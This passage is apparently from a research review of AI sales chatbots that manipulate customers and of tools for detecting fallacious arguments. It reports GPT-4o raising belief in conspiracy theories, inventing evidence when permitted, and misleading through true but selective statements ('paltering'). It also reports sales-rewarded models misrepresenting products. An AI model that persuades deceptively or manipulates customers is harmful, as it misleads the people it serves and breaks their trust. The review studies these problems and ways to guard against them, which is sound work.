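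Even if the first step worked, good ends would not make it respectful. Suppose the clinic's chatbot tells the woman that a famous footballer has had the vaccine, then explains the medical benefits. If the benefits alone would have persuaded her, mentioning the footballer was unnecessary. If they wouldn't have, she is having the vaccine because a footballer had it, and the clinic has bypassed her judgement.

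Lieto could reply that the opening only wins her attention, so that she hears the reasons and decides on those. This defends some openings well. A short true story about a patient can hold her attention without being presented as proof, and "your own doctor has it every year" is both quick and relevant. The makers could check an opening by imagining the chatbot later explaining why it chose those words. Susser and colleagues observe that people who discover they have been manipulated feel "played", and if the woman would feel that way, the clinic should find another opening.

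The two steps would be harder to defend in a shop. If a celebrity's name sells the chair, the conversation ends before the system gives its reasoned arguments, and a system rewarded for sales learns to sell without them.

### Telling the system to be accurate

The simplest technical remedy is an instruction to the model. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans, which included a test of such an instruction. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned them to a version of GPT-4o that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. Participants sent the model up to ten messages, then rated their belief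 again.

The first experiment used a model without its safety training, and the second used the standard model. In both, the instructions allowed the model to lie and invent evidence. The third used the standard model with an instruction to persuade "without lying or inventing evidence". Another AI model with web access rated the accuracy of the claims from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | People | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | Accuracy, for | Accuracy, against |
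|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training removed | 1,092 | +13.7 | −12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| Standard model | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| Standard model told to be accurate | 818 | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 | 91 |

The instruction barely reduced the model's persuasive effect when it argued against the theories, but reduced it by 59% compared with the standard model when it argued for them. Part of this fall came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to promote the theory, or began promoting it and then drifted into arguing against it. Participants in these conversations ended up believing the theory 14.4 points less.

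Costello and colleagues report that even when the model did promote the theory, its effect was 67% smaller than in the second experiment. This looks like a mistake, because their averages imply an effect of about 8 points in these conversations, which is 67% *of* the earlier effect. The real reduction was probably closer to a third.

The remaining effect came largely from what Costello and colleagues call "paltering", using true statements to create a false impression, for example by leaving out context or placing two facts side by side to suggest a link. In all three experiments, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims increased belief in the theories, by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points. An accuracy instruction therefore doesn't prevent selective emphasis or the omissions that steered readers in the e-book experiment. The instruction also asked for logical accuracy, but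 the researchers checked only whether the claims were true, so its effect on fallacies is unknown.

It is also unclear how much a seller would lose by instructing a chatbot to be accurate. The model had plenty of true material against most conspiracy theories and little in their favour, but there are true things to say for almost any chair. The seller of an average chair would probably lose very little, and the instruction would probably do little to stop the chatbot from recommending the wrong chair. It would matter more for a product that depends on false claims, such as a useless supplement. An ordinary sales prompt might not give the chatbot permission to lie, in which case adding the instruction would change less than it did here.

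Further training may weaken the instruction to be truthful. El and Zou's models had this instruction but still misrepresented products more often after training. A model also can't follow the instruction if it can't identify which of its claims are false. Wei and colleagues gave prosecutor models fabricated claims alongside the evidence and asked whether those claims were true. The longer a model had trained, the more often it labeled the same fabrications as true, and it did worse when the question came in the middle of a trial.

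The makers also can't rely on customers to notice when a system misleads them. In the first conspiracy experiment, people rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing the arguments in favor. A chatbot trained to maximize customer ratings instead of sales might therefore still learn to mislead. When a second conversation rebutted the false claims, belief in the theories fell to 5.8 points below where it had started, but few sellers would arrange such a conversation after a sale.

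### Penalising fallacies in training

A more direct approach is to train a model to avoid bad arguments. Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, took 1,968 short arguments that they assumed to be sound and had ChatGPT write four fallacious versions of each, covering 13 types of fallacy. They then trained two small models, Llama-2 and Mistral, to minimise this quantity:

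total loss = preference loss + λ × classification loss

The preference loss is high when the model fails to favour the sound argument over its fallacious counterpart. The classification loss is high when the model misidentifies the type of fallacy, and mistakes on common types count for more. λ sets the weight of the classification loss.

Training reduced the share of fallacious arguments, as judged by GPT-4, from 34.5% to 17% for Llama-2 and from 32.5% to 19.5% for Mistral. Llama-2 improved mainly because it made fewer faulty generalisations, which fell from 27.5% to 7%, while its appeals to emotion rose from 1% to 2.5%. On 100 topics from a different source, the trained Llama-2 still argued fallaciously 45% of the time, down from 58% before training.

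Prompting worked surprisingly well by comparison. When Mouchel and colleagues defined fallacies for the untrained models, gave two examples and told them to avoid fallacies, the fallacy rate fell from 55% to 21% for Llama-2 and from 38% to 18% for Mistral. These figures come from a smaller set of topics, so they aren't strictly comparable, but it makes sense for developers to try the prompt first.

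All these rates depend on GPT-4's judgement. A majority of human annotators agreed with it in 95.5% of cases, but they had seen its verdict before giving their own. When the researchers classified 200 arguments themselves, they found irrelevant reasons more often than GPT-4 did. Training against a judge teaches a model to avoid what that judge flags. If the judge also flags sound appeals to experts, such as citing climatologists, the model will learn to avoid those too.

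Mouchel and colleagues measured the quality of the arguments but not whether they changed anyone's mind, so their study can't show how much avoiding fallacies reduces persuasion. Wei and colleagues later combined a reward for persuasion with penalties for falsehoods and pressure, though not for fallacies. The penalties worked best together with guidance on acceptable strategies and a little training on honest examples. With all three, the small models balanced persuasion and honesty about as well as GPT-5.5, but the researchers still found the trade-off hard to manage. Training a model to detect fabrications did not, by itself, reliably make it more honest.

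A penalty also covers only the tactics on its list. Wei and colleagues class anchoring, in which an initial figure influences how people judge later ones, as acceptable, but Susser and colleagues list it among the biases that manipulators exploit. A chatbot trained with these penalties could therefore still mention a £900 chair first to make a £400 one seem cheap, without saying anything false or fallacious.

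### Keeping recommendation apart from promotion

The makers can also remove the motive for unfair advice by keeping ads separate from it, as OpenAI says it does in ChatGPT. The system that gives the advice would receive only the customer's request and facts about the products, not who pays or how much profit each product brings. It could also cover the same points for every product, including its main drawback and running costs, so that it couldn't attach caveats only to the rivals of a sponsored chair.

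In the e-book experiment, sales copy from the model more than doubled the share of readers who chose a sponsored book, so giving it up might reduce sales of those books. Sponsors would bear most of the loss, because readers who pass over a sponsored book can still buy another. A shop that earns its money from sponsors would also lose, since they would pay less for a position that sells fewer books.

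Separating ads from advice does not change the arguments inside the ads. It also fails to protect the advice if the advising system is rewarded for sales, because the system can learn to exaggerate the merits of whichever product the customer seems ready to buy, even if it has no information about sponsorship. A manufacturer whose chatbot sells only its own chairs has no independent recommendation to separate. Its customers would need the chatbot to tell them when another company's chair might suit them better, and a reward for sales will train it not to.

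## How fallacy detectors work and how to choose one

A company that rewards its chatbot for sales has little reason to look for the chatbot's bad arguments. Regulators, consumer groups and shoppers may want a program that finds them, and so may an advertiser who would rather catch a mistake before the public does. Detectors use different methods to judge a text, and the method affects what a detector costs and which errors it makes.

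One sentence of product copy is enough to compare them: "The Alder is our best-selling chair, so it's the right one for your back." It contains the same fallacious appeal to popularity as the chatbot's reply about the Alder.

### What detectors learn from

Developers train and test most detectors on collections of texts in which people have marked the fallacies. Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024), in *CoCoLoFa*, compare their own collection with several earlier ones, including the first three in this table:

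| Collection | Texts | Number | Without a fallacy | Types of fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOGIC | Examples from educational websites | 2,449 | 0 | 13 |
| Argotario | Question-and-answer pairs from a game about fallacies | 1,338 | 429 | 5 |
| Reddit corpus of Sahai, Balalau and Horincar | Comments from online discussions | 3,358 | 1,650 | 8 |
| CoCoLoFa | Comments on news articles, written for the collection | 7,706 | 3,130 | 8 |

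According to *Multitask Instruction-based Prompting for Fallacy Recognition* (2023), LOGIC's examples come from sites such as Quizizz and study.com, where students are supposed to recognise the fallacy. LOGIC contains no sound arguments, so a program that flagged every text as fallacious would get a perfect score on it. The other three datasets contain texts without a fallacy, but some of those may make no argument, and a detector would learn little from them about what a good argument looks like.

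The 143 people who wrote the comments in the CoCoLoFa dataset were each given a news article to respond to and, usually, a fallacy to use. GPT-4 suggested improvements to their drafts. Fallacies written to order may be easier to spot than those a copywriter hopes nobody will notice. Even so, two linguists who labelled a sample agreed only moderately (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They disagreed mostly about whether a comment was fallacious at all.

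*MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) merged earlier collections and re-annotated 200 of the texts, finding 260 fallacies. That is too few to train a detector, but the dataset is useful for testing one because it accepts more than one label where more than one is reasonable. One text argues that a candidate who won the last New Hampshire primary will therefore win the next. Either false causality or causal oversimplification counts as a correct label.

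A detector's results depend on how its training labels are defined as much as on the texts it learns from. CoCoLoFa's "appeal to authority" includes believing a real expert without further evidence, and its example is accepting evolution because the biologist Richard Dawkins says it is true. Helwe and colleagues define a fallacy as any argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. Both definitions cover the reasonable appeal to the climatologist. A detector trained on such labels would probably flag a physiotherapist who recommends the Alder after testing it on patients.

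None of these collections consists of advertisements. A search of the preprint server arXiv for a dataset of fallacies in advertising found none, although one may exist elsewhere. The book descriptions from the e-book experiment come close, but their labels identify sales strategies rather than bad arguments. The scores below therefore come from quizzes, comments and political debates, so they are a poor guide to how well a detector would work on sales copy. A detector trained on arguments about abortion and migration will have had few examples of discounts or midnight deadlines to learn from. Anyone who plans to use one on ads should first have people judge a few hundred ads of the kind it will check, and then compare its results with their judgments.

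### A classifier trained on examples

The simplest design is a fine-tuned text classifier. The developer starts with a small language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A final layer converts those numbers into a probability for each label. During training, the developer feeds in thousands of labelled texts and adjusts the model until its probabilities fit the labels. Given the Alder sentence, the finished classifier might return "appeal to popularity, 0.9", with no reason for the label.

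Labelling the texts costs the most. Training costs little. In *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, Jeong, Jang and Park (2025) trained their classifier in about half an hour on two graphics cards. Once trained, a classifier runs on its owner's computer and costs almost nothing per text.

A classifier's typical mistake is to react to vocabulary. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2025) warn in *An Explainable Framework for Misinformation Identification via Critical Question Answering* that classifiers flag harmless texts because those texts share words with fallacies in the training material. For example, the word "best-selling" might trigger a flag even in a decent argument such as "The Alder is our best-selling chair, so spare parts will be easy to find."

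Classifiers also do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. When Yeh and colleagues trained BERT on CoCoLoFa, it reached an F1 of 0.86 on held-out comments from the same collection, but only 0.63 on the Reddit corpus. On 500 real comments from the *New York Times* it reached 0.28, or 0.53 if fallacies outside CoCoLoFa's eight types also count. Advertisements differ from CoCoLoFa at least as much as those comments do, so a classifier not trained on labelled ads could easily do as badly on them.

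### Asking a language model

A developer can also skip the training and ask a large language model: "Does this text contain one of the following fallacies, and if so, which?" The model returns a label and, on request, an explanation. This method needs no labelled examples and costs a small fee per text.

Models asked in this way tend to flag too much. On the *New York Times* comments, GPT-4o caught 84% of the fallacies of the eight types, but only 21% of its flags were correct. Its F1 of 0.34 was the best of any detector in that test. Some of the false alarms were fallacies of other types, and counting them raises the share of correct flags to 52%.

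Jeong and colleagues tried to improve the answers by making the model think about the argument from several sides first. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes a counterargument to the text, an explanation of its reasoning and a statement of its goal.
2. It turns each of these into a question about the text. For the Alder, the counterargument might be that people buy the chair because it is cheap, and the question whether it could sell well for reasons unrelated to backs.
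3. It names a fallacy with the help of each question separately, and the program records how confident it was.
4. It receives the text again with all three questions, ranked by confidence, and gives its final label.

The confidence in step 3 is the highest value, over all the possible labels, of this sum:

confidence = log p(first token) + log p(second token) + …

Tokens are the word pieces that make up the label, and p is the probability the model gives each one. With natural logarithms, a label of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 scores −0.33. A score nearer to zero means more confidence. The whole procedure can take ten requests to a model per text, and it works only with models whose token probabilities are available.

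With GPT-4, the method raised accuracy from 40% to 49% on LOGIC and from 60% to 84% on Argotario. Accuracy on a collection about COVID-19 rose from 36% to 86%, but every accuracy reported for that collection is a multiple of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had only 14 texts. Questions based on explanations helped most and those based on counterarguments least, which seems reasonable because sound arguments can have counterarguments too.

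The method can generate irrelevant questions. Jeong and colleagues give the example "Annie must like Starbucks because all girls like Starbucks." From the goal of this text, the model generated a question about the speaker's attitude towards girls, which has little to do with whether the premise supports the conclusion. If Annie is a girl, the premise fully supports the conclusion, but the premise is false. Labelling the argument a faulty generalisation therefore blurs the distinction between a bad inference and a false claim.

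### Matching the text to known patterns

*Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, June 2026) took a different approach, starting from examples of each fallacy. One model explained why each training text in LOGIC was fallacious. A second read the texts and explanations for one type of fallacy at a time and extracted three to six patterns, replacing the subject matter with placeholders but keeping words like "because". One pattern for the appeal to popularity is roughly that because many people do X, X must be good. The detector then receives the patterns with a new text. It can either use them as background or pick the closest pattern before naming the fallacy.

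GPT-4o correctly classified 62.7% of LOGIC's test examples when asked directly, 73.2% when given the patterns as background, and 73.5% when it first matched each example to a pattern. The experiments covered six models and cost $75 in total. The method requires no training, but it still needs labelled examples from which to extract the patterns.

The Alder sentence fits the popularity pattern well, but so does the good argument for installing the messaging app that all your colleagues use. LOGIC contains no sound arguments, so testing on it cannot reveal whether a detector can tell the two apart. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) makes this criticism of fallacy benchmarks in general.

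A pattern can also fit several types of fallacy. In one test example, a doctor defends a drug because it has been standard practice in the department for years. The model chose popularity, while the official label was irrelevant authority. Papadopulos and colleagues call the model's choice reasonable. When they had a model output five patterns, the right fallacy was among them 88.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for its first choice.

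Patterns from LOGIC raised accuracy slightly on Reddit comments, from 82.8% to 84.7%, but lowered it slightly on presidential debates, from 67.3% to 65.5%. Including the most similar labelled example of each fallacy in the request raised accuracy on the debates to 81.7%. A regulator with a few hundred labelled ads might try that before anything more elaborate.

Waiting for a better model may help as much as a clever prompt. GPT-4o scored 62.7% on LOGIC with a plain question, well above the 49% that Jeong and colleagues got from the older GPT-4 with all four steps, although the two teams worded their instructions differently. Models newer than GPT-4o may do better still.

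### Identifying the scheme, then asking its questions

Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence split fallacy detection into two steps. One program identifies the argumentation scheme, and a second answers the scheme's critical questions. Any question that lacks a good answer explains why the argument was flagged.

Suppose both programs work perfectly. The first receives the Alder sentence and returns "popular practice", the scheme that justifies something because many people do it. The second then looks up the questions for this scheme. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), which describes a winning entry in a competition on generating critical questions, includes a ready-made set:

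| Critical question | What the program has to know | Answer for the Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Is the practice widespread enough to count as popular? | The chair's share of sales | Unknown. In a shop with forty models, the best seller may have 8% of sales |
| Does its popularity indicate its value? | Why people buy this chair | No. Few buyers choose it for a bad back |
| Might it be flawed despite its popularity? | How people with back pain get on with it | Unknown |

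The program flags the sentence and gives the second question as its reason. It would not flag the sentence about spare parts, which uses the same scheme. Manufacturers and repairers are more likely to stock parts for a chair that many people own, so the answer to the second question is yes. No other design here makes this distinction an explicit step, which is the best argument for the method.

The first program, however, did far worse on real arguments than on the kind it was trained on. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence trained it on textbook-style arguments that an OpenAI model had written and experts had checked. Its F1 across 20 schemes was 0.99 on other arguments of this kind but 0.01 on arguments from real broadcast debates. Merging the schemes into eight groups and training on 187 real arguments raised the debate score to 0.45. People leave out premises when they talk, and advertisers often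 leave out the conclusion too. A "Best seller" badge, for example, lacks even the "so" that signals an inference in the Alder sentence.

The second program did better, with an F1 of 0.74 with relevant background information and 0.71 without it. Human experts had gathered that information, but a detector would have to find the Alder's sales figures itself, and the shop may not publish them. One of the questions the program handled worst was whether there are signs that a large majority accepts a practice, which is close to the first question about the Alder.

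GPT-4 did worse at answering the questions, mainly because it answered yes to 53% of those whose correct answer was no. If it wrongly answered yes to the second question about the Alder, the fallacy would go undetected.

Errors also accumulate across questions. The trained program got roughly a quarter of its answers wrong. If a sound argument has three critical questions and the errors are independent, it passes all three only 0.75³, or 42%, of the time, so the detector would wrongly flag more than half of such arguments. A less strict rule, such as flagging an argument only when the program gives an unfavorable answer with high confidence, would reduce false alarms but miss more fallacies.

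Some critical questions have no agreed answer. For example, one argument is that gun owners, like drivers, should have to complete training first. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence treat this as possible misinformation because owning a gun is significantly different from driving a car, but supporters of the policy would say the difference doesn't matter. Their experts agreed only moderately on the answers to the critical questions (kappa 0.42). This is less of a problem in advertising, where many of the questions are about products and a test or a sales record can settle them.

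### Marking the words at fault

A shopper or copywriter would also want to know which words are the problem. *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026) describes a competition on this task, using 1,440 Italian social media posts about migration, climate change and public health. Two experts marked 20 types of fallacy in the posts. Where the experts still disagreed after discussion, the organisers kept both versions and averaged each system's scores against the two.

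The easier task was to name the fallacies in a post. The best system reached a micro F1 of 0.56, a measure that pools all decisions, so common fallacies count most. The harder task was to also mark the words that contained them. The best system scored 0.42 under strict rules, and another scored 0.51 under softer rules that gave half credit for naming the broader category of the right fallacy. Classifiers ranked first in both tasks, ahead of all the large language models.

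That ranking could mislead someone who wants to check ads. The system in Fenu and Atzori's *Unica at FadeIT* gave GPT-5 each post with similar labelled posts, and came fourth in the easier task with 0.50. But its F1 on appeals to authority was 0.51, compared with 0.07 for the winner. The winner did well on common types such as loaded language, which make up most of the data. In the harder task, no system scored above 0.26 on appeals to authority under the strict rules.

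Length explains part of the difficulty. Loaded language averages 2.5 words and is often easy to spot, while a case of cherry-picking (choosing only the convenient evidence) runs to 29 words. Even experts who see the same fallacy may disagree about where it starts and ends. In a post about an "American study" of a virus mutation, both experts marked those two words as a vague appeal to authority, but they disagreed about what was wrong with the rest of the sentence.

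Only 107 of the 1,152 training posts were free of fallacies according to both experts. A system trained on all these posts would tend to flag fallacies almost everywhere, which is a problem for a tool used on product pages.

### Speech and video

Radio ads and voice assistants present arguments in speech, so a speaker's tone might help a detector. *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (Mancini, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this idea on recordings of two US presidential debates from 2024. Two teams tried to detect fallacious sentences, and three others tried to name the type of fallacy in sentences already known to contain one. The organisers also ran simple systems of their own.

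| Input | Detecting: best team | Detecting: organisers' best system | Naming the type: best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Sound | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

All the figures are F1 scores, and the detection scores are very low. The test contained 229 fallacious sentences and 1,946 others, so a program that flagged every sentence would have scored 0.19.

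Adding sound to the transcript barely improved detection. This is weak evidence that tone is useless, because the annotators worked only from the text. If a speaker's voice turned an innocent sentence into a scare tactic, the annotators would have missed it, and a program that detected it would have been marked wrong. For now, anyone checking a radio or video ad should probably transcribe it and use a text detector, although a transcript leaves out the pictures and music.

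### Rewriting the argument

Some tools also rewrite the fallacies they find. *DISPUTool 3.0* (Goffredo, Dore and colleagues, 2025) presents a website that does this for US presidential debates. A version of BERT finds the fallacies, with a macro-F1 of 0.74 on debates from before 2024. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, then rewrites them, after training on 747 fallacies that the researchers had rewritten. More than half of these were loaded language, only 40 were appeals to popular opinion, and none were appeals to authority.

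Seventeen volunteers rated 15 rewrites by the best models the researchers tried. On a scale from 1 to 5, their ratings averaged 4.17 for how suitable the repair was and 3.76 for how convincing and coherent the result was. The site's own example shows how a rewrite can go wrong. A candidate had regretted the "very divisive, dark things" people had said about Muslims, and the rewrite claims that such statements "have caused division and concern". The rewrite is calmer, but it makes a claim about the effects of those statements that the candidate had not quite made and that would need its own evidence.

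Rewriting suits loaded language because removing the loaded words often leaves the argument intact. An appeal to popularity is harder to repair. If a program deletes the weak reason from the Alder sentence, only "The Alder is the right chair for your back" remains. A detector would not flag it, since a sentence with no argument contains no fallacy, but the customer is worse off because they can no longer see how poor the reason was. A fair repair would either limit the conclusion to something sales figures can support, such as a claim about the supply of spare parts, or add a real reason to think the chair helps backs. A program can limit the conclusion from the text alone, but to add a reason it needs facts about the chair, and a language model without them may invent some.

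### Which design for which job

A regulator reviewing thousands of ads can tolerate false alarms if staff check every flag before anyone acts on it. At GPT-4o's precision of 21%, staff would read about five flagged ads for each real fallacy, which is far less work than reading every ad. A regulator may also be able to demand sales records or test results from the seller, so its staff could answer critical questions that no program can answer from the text. A classifier on the regulator's own computers also gives the same text the same score every time, which a service run by another company may not do.

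The advertiser has fewer texts to check and already has most of the facts. A false alarm takes up only a few minutes of a copywriter's time, so it makes sense to use the most demanding method and ask every critical question. The questions could also remind the copywriter of something the ad left out.

A detector in the consumer's browser is the hardest case because it has to work quickly on any page, without labelled ads or company records, and with few false alarms. None of these designs seems accurate enough to call an ad fallacious without a person checking. A browser tool could instead show a question: "This page recommends the chair because it sells well. Is that a good reason for you?" The tool would have to identify the argument's scheme but not judge the argument, and a needless question does less harm than a false accusation. Detecting whether someone had paid for the recommendation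 would require a separate kind of detector.

| Use | Most suitable design | Why it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's batch review | A classifier trained on labelled ads as a first filter, then critical questions answered by staff. Until there are enough labelled ads, a language model given similar examples | Low cost per ad, and the regulator can ask the seller for evidence | The filter misses fallacies in unfamiliar wording |
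| Advertiser's check before publication | Scheme and critical questions, with a language model proposing the scheme and staff answering | Few texts, and the company knows the product | Staff delete the weak reason and keep the claim |
| Consumer's browser | One request to a language model, which identifies the scheme and shows a critical question without a verdict | Needs no labelled ads or sales records | The model picks the wrong scheme, or the shopper ignores the question |

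## How to test whether a detector can tell bad arguments from good ones

Developers selling fallacy detectors usually quote an F1 score. The score is of little use unless the test included sound arguments that look like fallacies. "The Alder is 62 cm wide, so it will fit under your 70 cm desk" is sound, but nearly any detector would accept it because it resembles no common fallacy. "The Alder is our best-selling chair, so spare parts will be easy to find" is a much better test, because it appeals to popularity just as the bad argument "The Alder is our best-selling chair, so it will be good for your back" does.

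Sellers cite experts, customer ratings and deadlines all the time, sometimes with good reason, so a detector for sales copy will have to handle many reasonable arguments that resemble fallacies. Boudry (2017) argues in *The Fallacy Fork* that every argument on the usual lists of fallacies has close relatives that are reasonable in many contexts, and that no argumentation scheme can separate the good ones from the bad.

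A fair test only requires people to agree that one particular appeal to popularity is good and another is bad. It doesn't have to settle whether Walton's critical questions succeed at their purpose of separating good arguments from bad ones.

### Fourteen arguments from 2023

Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild*. They wrote one sound and one fallacious argument for each of seven argumentation schemes. In one pair, the sound argument is that wearing black to a funeral is acceptable because most people do it. The fallacious one is that driving at least 10 miles per hour over the speed limit is acceptable because most people do it. Custom largely decides what dress is acceptable, but it doesn't make speeding safe.

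They gave all fourteen arguments to GPT-4 and to a RoBERTa classifier they had trained on Reddit comments and US presidential debates. Each detector classified every argument twice, once as fallacious or not, and once as one of four types of fallacy or "none".

| Detector and task | Fallacies flagged | Sound arguments flagged | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fallacy or not | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
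| RoBERTa, name the type | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| GPT-4, fallacy or not | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| GPT-4, name the type | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

On ordinary test texts from the same sources as its training data, RoBERTa had a macro-F1 of 0.80 at detecting whether a text contained a fallacy. GPT-4 had 0.51, barely better than guessing. Yet on the same task, GPT-4 told five look-alike pairs apart and RoBERTa only one, so choosing between them by F1 would have meant picking the model that was worse at distinguishing look-alikes.

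Fourteen arguments are too few to estimate error rates, and some of the official answers are doubtful. One supposedly sound argument rejects a car salesman's claim that petrol cars are more reliable than electric ones, because the salesman drives an electric car. This is weak evidence about reliability, since people buy electric cars for many reasons, such as cheap fuel. GPT-4 was arguably right to flag the argument.

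### Look-alikes in a competition

Touché's 2026 competition used look-alikes on a larger scale, with 115 fallacious arguments and 118 sound ones, all from Reddit comments. According to Touché (2026), the organisers chose each sound argument because its reasoning resembled a particular type of fallacy. For example, the test included legitimate appeals to authority as well as fallacious ones.

The official results from Touché (2026) show how differently the entries handled the sound arguments:

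| System, on ordinary text | Fallacies caught | Sound arguments wrongly flagged | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 78.3% | 16.9% | 0.807 |
| Second place | 63.5% | 12.7% | 0.751 |
| Tenth place | 92.2% | 55.1% | 0.665 |
| Organisers' language model | 77.4% | 77.1% | 0.460 |

Here macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for fallacious and sound arguments, so a system gains nothing by flagging everything. The language model that the organisers entered as a baseline flagged sound arguments as often as fallacious ones. Although the 77.4% might look impressive on its own, the model's flags gave no information about which arguments were fallacious.

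Entrants could also use a second, rewritten version of every text, and the best macro F1 rose to 0.957 with this version. The organisers made it with Claude Opus 4.6, which was given the correct labels. According to the Touché (2026) participant guidelines, the rewriting made the argument's scheme easier to identify and, in fallacious texts, made the bad reasoning "more explicit and central".

In an example from Touché's description of the task, rewriting turns a poor generalisation into a ridiculous one. Someone has had trouble with an old Honda, and so has a friend. In the ordinary version, this person concludes that "the whole Honda brand is overrated". In the rewritten version, the person concludes that "Every single Honda ever made is exactly the same way" and claims that two bad cars are all the proof anyone needs.

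The 0.957 is therefore almost no evidence of how well a detector would work in the field. To rewrite an advertisement in this way, someone would first have to know whether it was fallacious, which is what the detector is meant to determine. The rewriting also left clues in the vocabulary. A simple statistical model using only weighted word counts scored 0.875 on the rewritten texts, higher than any system scored on the ordinary ones. Copywriters have no reason to leave such clues, and a skilled copywriter will make a weak argument sound more reasonable.

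The competition also had a separate task, in which systems received only fallacious arguments and had to name the type of fallacy. On ordinary text, the team that came second at detecting fallacies scored 0.751 at detection and 0.859 at naming the type. The higher score for naming is surprising, because a random guess among eight types is right one time in eight, while a random guess between "fallacious" and "sound" is right half the time.

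### Recognising the scheme instead of the fault

Singh, Pathak and Singh's *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (September 2026) argues that a detector only has to recognise the argumentation scheme to name a fallacy. To decide whether there is a fallacy, it must also judge whether the speaker has used the scheme well. If a test contains almost no sound arguments that share a scheme with a fallacy, a detector can do well on it by recognising schemes alone.

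A scheme-matched valid argument is a sound argument that uses the same scheme as a fallacy and answers the critical question that the fallacy fails to answer. The researchers first checked how common these arguments are in the "no fallacy" class of four collections: CoCoLoFa, the Reddit corpus, Argotario and MAFALDA. Two volunteers classified 183 texts and found that 85 made no argument, 95 argued in a way unrelated to the fallacies in question, and only three were scheme-matched valid arguments. The volunteers often disagreed about which texts belonged in this last group, so the exact number is uncertain, but such arguments are clearly rare.

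The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the missing arguments. For each fallacious comment, it wrote two new ones on the same topic, at about the same length and in the same casual style. Applied to the Alder, the method would produce something like this:

| Text | Example | Scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Original fallacy | "It's our best-selling chair, so it's the right one for your back." | Popularity |
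| Scheme-matched valid argument | "Most people with bad backs who tried all our chairs for a month chose this one, so it's a good bet for yours." | Popularity |
| Wrong-scheme control | "In three large trials, office workers had less back pain with this chair, so it will probably help you." | Generalisation from a sample |

Another model, DeepSeek, discarded arguments that had drifted from the required scheme. This left 655 matched arguments and 738 controls based on CoCoLoFa.

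A classifier trained on CoCoLoFa wrongly flagged 16.6% of the collection's sound texts as fallacious, compared with 58.9% of the matched arguments. For a version trained and tested on Reddit comments, the false-positive rate rose from 5.7% to 62.0%. Taken alone, these increases could mean that machine-written arguments confuse classifiers, or that careful arguments are harder to judge.

The controls make both explanations unlikely. Gemini wrote them in the same way, so if its style were the problem, the classifier should have mistaken both kinds of text for the original fallacy about equally often. It gave the controls the original fallacy's label only 0.4% of the time, and the label matching the scheme they used 85.9% of the time. In the example, it would call the argument from three large trials a hasty generalisation. The classifier had learned to recognise schemes, and it treated nearly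 every use of one as a fallacy.

Three volunteers accepted 67 of a sample of 72 matched arguments as sound. The classifier flagged 30 of the 53 accepted arguments that came from CoCoLoFa. The volunteers accepted only 78% of the appeals to authority. They also accepted only 31 of 40 controls, so some of the classifier's flags on the controls were probably correct. That hardly affects the main finding, which depends on which label the classifier chose.

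Singh, Pathak and Singh warn that the 58.9% figure depends on how Gemini wrote the arguments as well as on the classifier, so it doesn't estimate how a detector would perform in the field. They also found 13 sound arguments written by people that resemble fallacies. The classifier flagged 7 of these, compared with 21 of 110 other genuine arguments. The higher rate for look-alikes is consistent with the Gemini result, but 13 texts are too few to measure it precisely.

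A detector that passed this test would still be easy to deceive. Gemini turned bad appeals to authority into good ones by replacing the irrelevant source with a relevant expert and mentioning the minimum credential. A seller can also mention a credential, including an invented one. A detector that could distinguish physiotherapists from tax lawyers would accept "physiotherapist Maria Lund recommends it" even if Maria Lund did not exist.

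### Language models and the wording of the question

The same researchers tested three language models with no special training in finding fallacies. They first asked each model to name the type of fallacy or answer "none". Then they asked only whether there was a fallacy.

| Detector | Collection's own sound texts flagged | Matched arguments flagged | Difference with the yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
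| Trained classifier | 16.6% | 58.9% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | −7.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | −33.2 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | −25.6 points |

The models also tended to confuse schemes with fallacies when they had to name a type, but the jump was much smaller than the classifier's, and Qwen showed no clear jump. Sonnet 5, the most capable of the three, matched labels to schemes less strongly than Haiku 4.5 did. Singh, Pathak and Singh conclude that the effect is weaker in more capable models, but two models from one company are weak evidence for a trend. The models also had to answer without step-by-step reasoning, so a tool that allows it might do better.

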